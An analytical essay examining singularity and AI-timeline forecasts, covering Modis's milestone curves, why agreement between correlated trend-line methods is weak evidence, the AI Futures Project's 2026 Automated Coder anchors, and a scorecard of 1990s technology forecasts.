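Modis raised the objection himself in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. Important events from the distant past are harder to recall, he wrote, and this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

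The case for acceleration is still strong without any chart. Makers of stone hand axes kept much the same design for hundreds of thousands of years, and nothing people use today has stayed the same for nearly as long. The objection is to the exact straight line and the end date, since faded memory could produce both whether or not change was speeding up.

Physicists' accounts of the early universe are a useful comparison because they count time forward from the beginning. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* describes a slowdown after the Big Bang, followed by acceleration on Earth. Modis's list can't show the slowdown because it groups the Big Bang "and associated processes" into a single milestone. If he had counted the first second, the first few minutes and the first atoms separately, his chart would have shown the fastest change at the start.

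Lists drawn up in earlier periods would provide a good test. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, one of Modis's sources, has been published since the eighteenth century, so someone could fit a separate hyperbola to the major events in the editions of 1800, 1850, 1900 and 1950. If all four curves pointed to the 2020s, Korotayev's law would have strong support. If the date moved forward with each edition, the trend would mostly reflect how well people remember recent events. Deleting the recent events from a modern list isn't a substitute, because the older events on it would still be the ones that stand out today.

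A fixed rule for choosing events would also help, if someone wrote it before collecting any dates and could apply it equally well to every period. For example, archaeologists could count the new types of tool in each layer, although they would have to correct for the fact that less survives from older layers. No such rule could easily cover stars, flowering plants and the printing press, so the chart would probably have to cover a single field.

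### The milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018

Modis fitted two curves to his 28 milestones. In the exponential version, the change per milestone grows by a constant factor, so the gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor and add up to a finite time. In the logistic version, the change per milestone peaks in the mid-1990s and then falls, so the gaps lengthen again. He preferred the logistic curve. In his 2012 chapter he called its slightly better fit a weak argument and relied mainly on what each curve predicted.

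In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of the original paper, Modis (2020) reports that the exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic curve predicted the next one around 2033. He judged that no new milestone had arrived by 2020, and took this as confirmation that there was no need for a singularity.

Modis also judged what counted as a milestone. A supporter of the exponential could have proposed the smartphone for 2008, and either CRISPR gene editing or the success of neural networks for 2015, each off by a few years. These seem no weaker than some of the older entries. Modis's later list makes his verdict harder to defend. The latest milestone in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) is a cluster of "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", dated 2023, although billions of people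 were using social media well before 2020.

The exponential still fails regardless of his judgement, because by 2022 it required a new milestone every six days, with infinite change less than a year later. Nobody applying a reasonable standard could find that many. A slower curve is harder to rule out. If the next milestones after 1995 had followed Korotayev's hyperbola, they would have come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026, and a determined compiler could probably find a candidate for each.

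The logistic forecast hasn't done well either. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. The logistic curve predicted a gap of 38 years between the two, but the gap was 28 years, shorter than any before it, even though Modis had placed the peak of change in the mid-1990s.

He then fitted a new logistic curve to 14 human milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. Its peak lies between the Internet and AI, which converts to a date of roughly 2016. This is about twenty years later than the peak from his earlier list, published 23 years before. We would expect such a shift if compilers tend to find their own period the most eventful in history, but two lists by one person are weak evidence.

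The new data show no decline. None of the gaps on the 2026 list is longer than the one before it, and nobody can calculate the change that AI introduced until the next milestone comes. The downturn therefore comes entirely from the shape of the logistic formula, which Modis chose because he expected complexity to rise and fall.

The new list also drew on narrower sources. Modis used Sagan's calendar, a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, a list he had made with a colleague, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and he names four scientists who contributed, two of them laureates. Each saw his list before suggesting one or two additions. ChatGPT was trained on human writing, much of it recent, so its list is likely to favour recent events, as people's lists do. Several dates also changed a great deal. In 2002 Modis dated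 the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago, and in 2025 he dated it to 700,000 years ago.

Modis now expects the next milestone around 2050 and suggests it will be a cluster of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The date comes from his curve, but the fields are his own guess. Broderick forecast the Spike from most of the same fields, and the latest date he gave for it was also around 2050. But Modis expects this milestone to add less complexity than AI did and to mark the start of diminishing returns.

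## When agreement between trend lines is evidence

Modis expects his next milestone in about 2050, Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047, Kurzweil names 2045, and Johansen and Sornette name 2052. These dates come from quite different data, so a reader who finds fault with every method may still wonder why the dates are so close. Methods with nothing in common usually go wrong by different amounts, so when they give the same answer, the simplest explanation is that the answer is right. But methods that share an error can also agree on a wrong answer.

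### Counting molecules

The standard example of such agreement is in *Les Atomes* (1913), where the French physicist Jean Perrin collected more than a dozen determinations of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of any substance (about two grams of hydrogen gas, for instance). The determinations started from phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, the random jiggling of resin grains in water, the blue of the sky, and the helium that radium gives off. All the results lay between about 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³, though they could have differed by a factor of a million. This agreement would be very hard to explain if matter weren't made of molecules, and Perrin's list helped to convince most of the remaining sceptics that atoms exist.

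Even these methods weren't entirely independent. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³, and nearly all of Perrin's values are higher. The ones he got from resin grains were 8 to 15 per cent too high, which suggests that those experiments shared a fault. A fault of that size couldn't have produced the wider agreement by itself, but it made the second digit from the grain experiments unreliable. Perrin's methods were therefore independent enough to show that molecules exist, but not to determine Avogadro's number precisely. Forecasters of a transition need both kinds of result, because they want to establish that it will happen and in which decade.

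Perrin's methods also measured a single quantity, so if two of them had given very different numbers, at least one would have been wrong. In Broderick's case, forecasts could put an assembler, a computer with the power of a brain and an uploaded mind in three different centuries and all be right. Anyone who treats the technologies' shared date as meaningful has to explain why they should arrive together. The usual explanation is that they depend on one another, but then their dates aren't independent.

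### Robustness and its critics

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (1981) called a result robust if people can reach it in several independent ways, and he described how those ways can seem independent when they aren't. For years, biologists' mathematical models agreed that group selection, natural selection between groups instead of individuals, would rarely have much effect. The biologist Michael Wade, whose experiments with flour beetles had shown strong effects, found that the models shared several simplifying assumptions, all unfavourable to group selection. Each new model had seemed to confirm the others but had mostly repeated their assumptions.

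In a more general criticism, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) argued that if one of several models must be true, anything they all imply is also true. But if the models could all be false, their agreement might come from something they have in common. The curves fitted in singularity forecasts could all be false, since nobody knows that any of them is right.

Under a more practical rule from Jonah Schupbach (2018), a new method adds support when it rules out a particular rival explanation of the agreement so far. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water in 1827, he had to consider whether they moved because they were alive. More pollen from other plants wouldn't have answered that, so he tried powdered minerals, and they moved too. By this rule, a fourth extrapolation of computer prices adds little to the first three. A forecast that doesn't use computer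 prices could rule out a mistake about computing. Hanson made one in 1998 from the growth of the world economy, and it gave a date of about 2150.

### Would the dates have agreed anyway?

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the dates are to agree if a transition is coming and how likely they are to agree if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a transition by the ratio of the first probability to the second. If the prior odds are even and the two probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent, agreement raises the probability of a transition from 50 to 90 per cent. If they are 90 and 80 per cent, agreement raises it only to 53 per cent.

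People who find agreement impressive usually assume that the second probability is tiny, which would be true if forecasters' dates were scattered at random. Three dates picked at random from a century will all fall within twenty years of one another about one time in ten, and six will about one time in 600.

Forecasters have reasons to avoid dates that are very near or very far away. A forecast for five years away can soon be checked, and few readers care about one for 150 years away. If every forecaster named a year between 20 and 40 years ahead regardless of the evidence, forecasts made at the same time would all agree to within twenty years, so their agreement would not be evidence that a transition was coming.

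Dates can also agree for more specific reasons, most often because one trend drives several forecasts. Merkle based his date for molecular manufacturing on the shrinking of chip components. Genetics also depended on cheap computing, because laboratories read DNA in short fragments that a computer has to piece together. Celera, which raced the public Human Genome Project, used one of the largest civilian computers of its day to do this. If computing had stopped getting cheaper in 2000, progress in both fields would probably have fallen behind the forecasts, but the forecasts might still have agreed with each other.

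But the dependence is only partial. The cost of reading a human genome fell roughly in line with the cost of computing until 2007. Laboratories then switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once, and the cost fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to about $30,000 three years later, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Computing became only a few times cheaper over the same period. Large, unexpected changes in genetics can therefore happen without similar changes in computing, so a carefully measured trend from genetics would be better independent evidence than Merkle's trend in chip components.

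Forecasters can also share data. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil all relied on much the same record of computer hardware, De Long estimated early world output from population, and one of Kurzweil's fifteen lists of milestones was an average of most of the others. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how to combine the opinions of experts who share some information. Suppose two forecasters each average 30 equally accurate measurements, and 20 of these are the same. Together they have 40 different measurements. Averaging their two answers gives the shared measurements twice the weight of the others, so the result is only as accurate as an average of 36 separate measurements.

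Trend lines can agree because of how writers choose them, even when the data are separate. Some of Stine's curves had stalled by the time Broderick replaced them with others. Each writer could honestly report that the important curves of his time were rising, because curves that had flattened no longer seemed important.

A writer who can choose which technologies to include will also find clusters by chance. Suppose the crossing dates of twenty technologies are scattered at random over the next 200 years. An average thirty-year stretch contains three of them, but the most crowded one usually contains about six. A book that covered those six and left out the other fourteen would describe a striking convergence.

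Finally, people may adjust their results towards the answer they expect. Between 1928 and 1941, physicists published five measurements of the speed of light that agreed to within 10 km/s, and all five were at least 14 km/s too low. Four used the same type of optical shutter, so they may have shared a fault. But Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986), who studied the history of such measurements, also suspected that experimenters, without being dishonest, look hard for mistakes when a result is far from the accepted value and stop looking once it is close.

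Forecasters have much more freedom than physicists. With a threshold as uncertain as the computing power of the brain, they can defend any date in a range of 15 years or more. Broderick may have been adjusting his estimate in this way when he halved an interval in genetics and arrived at "the usual timetable".

### Lines that rise together

Charts of several technologies rising side by side don't show that the technologies are linked, though writers often present them as if they do. The statistician Udny Yule (1926) explained why. Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of marriages in England and Wales fell, and so did the death rate. The correlation between the two was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, but nobody thinks church weddings caused deaths. In a series with a trend, each year's value is close to the previous year's, so 46 years of data contain far less information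 than 46 unrelated observations.

The economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold (1974) tested this with simulated data. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, which are series that move up or down by a random amount at each step. A standard statistical test should have found a relationship in about 5 per cent of the pairs, but it found one in roughly three-quarters. Costs in Farmer and Lafond's simplest model also follow a random walk, but with a steady drift, which makes false matches even more likely. The logarithm of the number of transistors on a chip and the number of episodes of a long-running soap opera both follow nearly straight lines over time, so they correlate almost perfectly.

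Comparing the trends' yearly changes, after subtracting each trend's average growth, is more useful. If chips and DNA sequencing tend to have unusually good years together, something probably drives both. The collapse in sequencing costs after 2007 had no counterpart in chips, which counts against a very tight link. But this comparison can't rule out a slow common cause, such as a decline in research spending that would hold back both fields for decades.

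### How many forecasts are there?

Statisticians can express shared error as a smaller number of forecasts. Suppose *n* forecasts each have a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average forecast is then

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

With *m* independent forecasts of the same quality, it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

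*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This is the equivalent number of independent forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1985) developed this kind of comparison in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that dependence can greatly reduce the value of extra sources. The table gives some results.

| Forecasts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
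| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.23 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Six forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 1.2 independent forecasts, and adding more can't raise the total above 1.25. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) considers how much one more expert adds to a correlated group. Here, a seventh forecast raises the total from 1.20 to 1.21.

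Forecasts can have a correlation of 0.8 even if the forecasters don't copy one another. Suppose a typical mistake about the future of computing shifts every date by 10 years, and each forecast has a separate error of about 5 years. The correlation is the shared fraction of the variance, 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. One forecast then has a typical error of 11.2 years, and the average of six has a typical error of 10.2 years. If the six forecasts were independent, the typical error of their average would be 4.6 years.

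Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of the singularity, and a value can't be taken from another field because agreement between experts varies widely from field to field, as *Why Are Experts Correlated?* points out. The formula also assumes that all the forecasts are equally good. Still, the table shows that getting a rough estimate of ρ matters more than collecting more dates. At a correlation of 0.5, going from six forecasts to twenty adds the equivalent of only 0.2 independent forecasts.

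### One route or all of them

Broderick's 2000 paper describes seven interacting paths to the Spike. How the paths combine determines whether seven make a stronger argument than one.

Suppose three independent routes each have a 50 per cent chance of success by 2050. The chance of a transition is 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³) if any one of them is enough, but 12.5 per cent (0.5³) if all three are necessary. The same three forecasts are therefore consistent with a transition being very likely or very unlikely.

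The expected date also depends on whether the transition needs only one route to succeed or all of them. Suppose the date for each route follows a bell curve with a median of 2050 and a typical error of 15 years. With three independent routes, the median date is about 2038 for the first to succeed and about 2062 for the last. With seven, the dates are about 2030 and 2070. A forecaster who believes that any one route is enough, and that the routes are independent, should expect the transition well before the years around which the separate dates cluster.

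Several paths help most when each is unlikely to succeed. Seven independent paths with a 10 per cent chance each give a 52 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But suppose all seven need the same breakthrough in computing, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and each would then have an independent 50 per cent chance. Each path still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 20 per cent, because all seven fail if the breakthrough doesn't come.

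Broderick's paths look more like the second case. Several, including human-level AI, the direct enhancement of human intelligence, and uploading, begin with more powerful computers. Broderick also writes that AI "might very well require nanotech", or at least a thorough command of biology starting from DNA. If so, AI isn't a separate path, because it can't succeed if nanotechnology and biology both fail.

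But he may have meant mainly that the paths would help one another, in which case their dependence is partly an advantage. Suppose each of three paths has a 90 per cent chance of success if computing keeps getting cheaper and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't, with both outcomes equally likely. Each path still has a 50 per cent chance overall, as before, but the combined chances change.

| Outcome by 2050 | Unrelated routes | Routes with a shared driver |
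|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds | 87.5% | 63.5% |
| All three succeed | 12.5% | 36.5% |

The shared driver nearly triples the chance that all three technologies arrive by 2050, so it makes the Spike more likely by then if the Spike needs AI, nanotechnology and genetics together. If any one of them is enough, the shared driver makes the Spike less likely, because it lowers the chance that at least one arrives. In either case, the three forecasts aren't separate evidence, because a mistake about computing would affect them all.

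### Three anchors for one date

Forecasters of AI still treat agreement between methods as evidence. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project tried to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group had previously relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knew how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. It therefore added two other measures, or "anchors", which were coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies) and the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer.

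All three gave similar dates. The group took this as "a somewhat encouraging sign" that its forecasts were robust, and Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had independently produced basically the same answer.

This case resembles Perrin's more than Broderick's does in one way, because the three methods estimate the date of a single event. They also have different weaknesses. Engineers may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but that wouldn't affect METR's tests. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, but that doesn't affect revenue. Revenue depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers, and the other two measures don't depend on either. The group also didn't choose the new anchors only after seeing that they agreed. Someone had already suggested uplift studies, and possibly revenue, as alternatives to METR's trend in a discussion of an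 earlier forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), on the forum LessWrong.

But all three dates come from the same model. It measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in software. The group links this to a general index of AI capability from Epoch AI, which the group put at 161 and rising by 15 points a year. Each anchor gives an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the model converts that into a date. If the index rose by only 10 points a year from then on, all three waits would be about 50% longer, so the original dates would all be too early despite agreeing with each other.

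The choice of model can matter far more than the choice of anchor. When the AI Futures Project changed its model in December 2025, its date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, largely because of a new assumption about how much AI speeds up research (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). Comparing anchors within the new model cannot show whether that assumption is right.

The forecasters also had to choose many of the inputs by judgement. For the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. The method extrapolates the uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means that AI gives no help. This has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. He estimated five months per doubling, which gives a total of 21 months and a date of about May 2028. In April, AI Futures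 Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already put his median for the same milestone in mid-2028.

The data were consistent with very different dates. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and one of 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

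The doubling time is just as uncertain. Anthropic's surveys imply about two months, but that figure comes from comparing the median of a group chosen for heavy use of its coding tool with an average from a later survey. The forecasters lengthened it to three and a half months because the model in the later survey was unusually capable. Kokotajlo raised his figure to five months, partly in deference to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and to Lifland, another of the forecasters. That may well have improved the estimate, but it also made the forecasters' views less independent.

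The group acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the numbers, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift estimates.

The revenue forecast required similar choices. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold. They also had to guess how much revenue a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. At those growth rates, a tenfold error in that guess changes the date by only 14 to 17 months. As with the hardware forecasts of the 1990s, fast growth keeps the dates close together even when the thresholds are little more than guesses.

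Kokotajlo found further support in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. He judged that progress had run at about 75 per cent of the scenario's speed, which puts the Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60 per cent, it would arrive in early 2028. He called this "interesting convergence" with the three anchors and moved his forecast a month earlier. But he had also helped to write the scenario, so this is hardly a fourth independent method. The indicators also disagreed with one another. Measured against the scenario, uplift had advanced much more slowly than the rest, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

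If the three anchors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the anchors count as 1.5 independent estimates. If the correlation is 0.8, they count as 1.15. The 1.15 figure seems closer for errors about the overall pace of AI progress, since all three anchors take that pace from the same model. The 1.5 figure may be fair for errors about the threshold, where the anchors differ.

New evidence changed the forecasts within three months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The biggest reason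 was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the forecasters calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even the most aggressive of their August models had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speedup by November.

If METR is right, the August forecasts underestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research. None of the three anchors revealed the error, because it was in the model they shared, so their agreement was not evidence against it.

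The November post again offers dates from several methods.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The August model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating "research taste", the ability to choose good research ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much extra speed-up each point of capability brings | July or December 2027 |
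| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods overlap even more than the August anchors do. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the model in the first row. The last row and the December date in the third row both rely on staff's reports of their own speed-up. Much of the evidence also concerns one company, Anthropic.

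The dates also agree less well than they seem to. The earliest and latest are only about 16 months apart, but when the forecasters published them, the earliest was three months away and the latest about nineteen. The methods all put the milestone in the near future, though the longest predicted wait is about six times the shortest.

Other people changed their forecasts in the same weeks. Mother Jones describes those who worry most about extreme risks from AI as a small world, and notes that two of the three alarmed forecasters it quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, are married to each other. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks many of them should have changed their minds months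 earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. When several forecasters move their dates after reading the same report, their agreement is mostly evidence that they all found it convincing. If METR's estimate is too high, they will probably all have to push their dates back.

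## How the dated forecasts have turned out

Many of the 1990s forecasts gave dates between 2005 and 2020, so readers can now check them against what happened, as earlier readers could with Stine's. This can reveal a mistake that every forecaster shares, which comparing their dates with one another can't.

The table scores twelve individual forecasts and one long list of forecasts. A forecast counts as right if the thing it described existed by the end of the latest year it gave. Forecasts marked BT come from British Telecommunications' 1996 report on the period to 2020, which Broderick summarises.

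| Forecast | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT: computers that program themselves | 2005 | AI began writing useful programs in the early 2020s | Over 15 years late |
| BT: full voice interaction with machines | 2005 | Phones had limited voice assistants from 2011 and fluent ones from about 2024 | Late |
| Clemmensen: superintelligence on the Internet | May 2006 | Nothing of the kind | Wrong |
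| Moravec: multipurpose robots | 2010 | Companies are still testing them | Wrong |
| Drexler: molecular assembler | About 2015 | Nobody has built one | Wrong |
| BT: AI that emulates the brain | 2016 | AI now matches people at many mental tasks, but doesn't copy the brain | Wrong |
| BT: genetic links to all diseases | 2016 | Researchers know thousands of links and are still finding more | Wrong |
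| Kurzweil: 105 predictions for 2019 | 2019 | Volunteers judged about a quarter at least weakly true | Mostly wrong |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 computer equal to a brain | About 2020 | $1,000 bought about 1 per cent of his threshold in 2023 | Wrong |
| Merkle: atom-sized components, leading to assemblers | 2020 | The closest wires on advanced chips are about 20 nanometres apart | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: AI beyond human level | 2005–2020 | Not by 2020 | Wrong |
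| BT: average Western lifespan of 100 | 2020 | Life expectancy that year was about 77 in the US and 80 in the EU | Wrong |
| Moravec: cheap hardware equal to a brain | 2020s | $1,000 bought about his threshold in 2023 | Right |

These forecasts aren't a random sample, because they include some of the boldest dated claims of the period. Less dramatic forecasts did better. The prime number Broderick forecast was found on time, and Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. But for every miss in the table, the forecaster expected the technology too early.

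The one success and one of the failures depend on the same measurement, how much computing $1,000 buys. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, but *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a blog post on his record, points out that his own data fall short of this by two orders of magnitude. That leaves about 10¹⁴, which is Moravec's threshold of 100 million MIPS. Moravec's hardware forecast was therefore right, if the simple arithmetic that AI chips do counts in full. He also expected intelligence to follow soon after the hardware. AI has improved enormously, but the best systems run on machines that cost far more than $1,000.

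If computing per dollar keeps rising by about a third a year, as Epoch estimated for graphics chips, $1,000 will buy Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ in about 2039, but it won't buy the 10²⁶ he expected by the mid-2040s until about 2120. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites a 2011 study in which Martin Hilbert and Priscila López found that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. Extended to the mid-2040s, this trend also gives the computing power Kurzweil predicted. But this trend and Kurzweil's cover the same industry during the same boom, so their agreement couldn't show whether the boom would last.

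### Forecasts still open

| Forecast | Date | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: AI passes a strict Turing test | 2029 | Judges, under rules he published in 2002 |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 2030 | No agreed test |
| Moravec: machines with humanlike competence | 2039 | No agreed test |
| Kurzweil: people merge with AI | 2045 | Brain implants with millions of channels |

Vinge was right about the early limit of his range. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005, and it did not. Broderick gives Vinge's expected date as "perhaps 2025 or 2030", and 2025 has passed.

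Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029 is the easiest to judge because he made a public bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In a Turing test, judges converse by text with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took the AI model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which give a judge far more chances to identify the machine.

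Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, unlike his forecast for 2029, depends on brain implants. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, it requires a connection between brain and computer with at least a few million channels. The implants that Neuralink began putting into patients in 2024 have 1,024 electrodes. To reach even two million by 2045, the number would have to double about every two years. In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of brain cells researchers could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. The 2045 forecast could therefore be decades too early even if the 2029 forecast is right.

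### Did the fields advance together?

The first table includes forecasts of an assembler, brain-like AI and hundred-year lifespans, all for dates between 2015 and 2020. If these fields had been heading for a joint transition, the three advances should have arrived together, even if late.

The technologies have advanced at different rates, with AI moving fastest. By METR's measurements, the best models can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week. Robots are well behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, but most of them repeat a few programmed movements. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have staff steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

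Molecular manufacturing has barely begun. In 1989, IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and in 2012 an Australian-led team built a transistor around a single phosphorus atom. Both teams used the tip of a scanning microscope, which handles very few atoms at a time, while a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Drexler has complained that governments spent their nanotechnology money on new materials instead of assemblers. That may explain part of the delay, but it is also a reason not to predict when assemblers will arrive from how fast chips have shrunk, because chip development received much more funding.

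Progress in genetics has been uneven. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, a bigger drop than most people expected. But this has had little effect on lifespans. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by only about six and a half years since 1990, and that the gains were slowing.

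The next table applies the method of the 1990s to recent data, by extending one trend in each field to a threshold.

| Measure | Recent pace | Threshold | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can finish half the time (METR) | Doubles every 3.6 months | A month of work | 2027 |
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Up a third a year | 10¹⁶ | About 2039 |
| Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations | Up 0.22 years a year, from about 83 in 2019 | 100 | About 2095 |
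| Neurons in the largest complete wiring diagram of an adult animal | Doubles every 4.3 years | 86 billion, a human brain | About 2107 |

The last row has only two data points, the wiring diagrams of a worm with 302 neurons, published in 1986, and of a fruit fly with about 139,000, published in 2024. Two points are too few to make 2107 a serious forecast, and all the objections in earlier sections apply to the other thresholds. Molecular manufacturing has no row because nobody has measured a series that leads to an assembler. But today's dates are spread over eighty years, so they lack the agreement that Broderick's argument starts from.

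On these trends, a Spike that requires all of the technologies would come near the end of the century or later. One that requires only AI could come much sooner, but the forecasts for nanotechnology and genetics would be irrelevant to its date. Broderick's range of 2030 to 2050 fits neither case well.

A defender of the convergence argument could reply that AI will speed up progress in the other fields, and there is some evidence for this. Software based on neural networks traced most of the fruit fly's neurons, and people then corrected its mistakes. AI also now predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists used to work out slowly by experiment. If AI becomes far more capable, the slow trends in the table may suddenly steepen. But the technologies would then arrive one after another, with AI first, and forecasters would need to study AI and how much it helps laboratories, because the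 other technologies' past trends would be of little use in predicting when they arrive.

Earlier forecasts were similarly uneven. Broderick mentions predictions made in 1973 by the futurist FM-2030, who correctly foresaw faxes, satellite phones and something like the Internet. But FM-2030 was much too early in expecting planes in the late 1980s that could reach anywhere on Earth in under forty minutes, and a dramatic postponement of ageing by 1985.

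Productivity gives a rough measure of progress across all the fields, since it weights each technology by its economic importance. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that US productivity grew by 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984 but by 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019. Within the later period, it grew by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004 and by 18 per cent between 2005 and 2019. Growth slowed even though computing was improving very rapidly throughout. These figures end before the recent growth of AI, so they can't show what it will do, but they count against the idea that technology as a whole was already accelerating when forecasters drew their curves in the 1990s.

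### How accurate long forecasts usually are

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Their list offers the closest thing to a systematic test of forecasts across many fields for a single date. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists score it. The panel judged fewer than half the forecasts good and timely. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, and no other field did nearly as well. Albright suggested that steady trends in computing, already apparent in 1967, made accurate forecasts possible.

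*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found much the same split between forecasts about information and those about physical things. Ten senior scientists at the US Army scored 81 forecasts for 2020, made by five authors in the 1990s, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

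An average of 0.76 is surprisingly good for forecasts made this far ahead, but the scoring was lenient about timing. A technology counted if anyone in the world had fully tested it, sold it or used it experimentally by 2020, so a forecast for 2020 was scored as correct even if the technology arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats. The lowest category score was 0.50, for weapons used against targets in direct view, but that category's nine statements could not all have come true because they included two contradictory pairs. For example, one author expected no laser weapons on aircraft, while two others expected aircraft to shoot each other down with them.

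A stricter rule gives a much lower success rate. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful only if the event came early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the predicted wait. For a forecast twenty years ahead, that allows six years either way. Kott and Perconti report that 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, and 14 per cent of longer ones. The study left out forecasts for more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so it doesn't cover most of Broderick's range. The 30 per cent margin would extend the deadline for BT's forecast of brain-like AI to 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and a lenient scorer might count that as a success. The margin wouldn't change the result for any other failure in the first table.

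Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two significantly affected accuracy: how far ahead it looked and the method used. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. This supports using trend lines to predict dates. But most of the 1990s dates were judgements or used a trend line for only part of the calculation, so they didn't fully benefit from quantitative methods.

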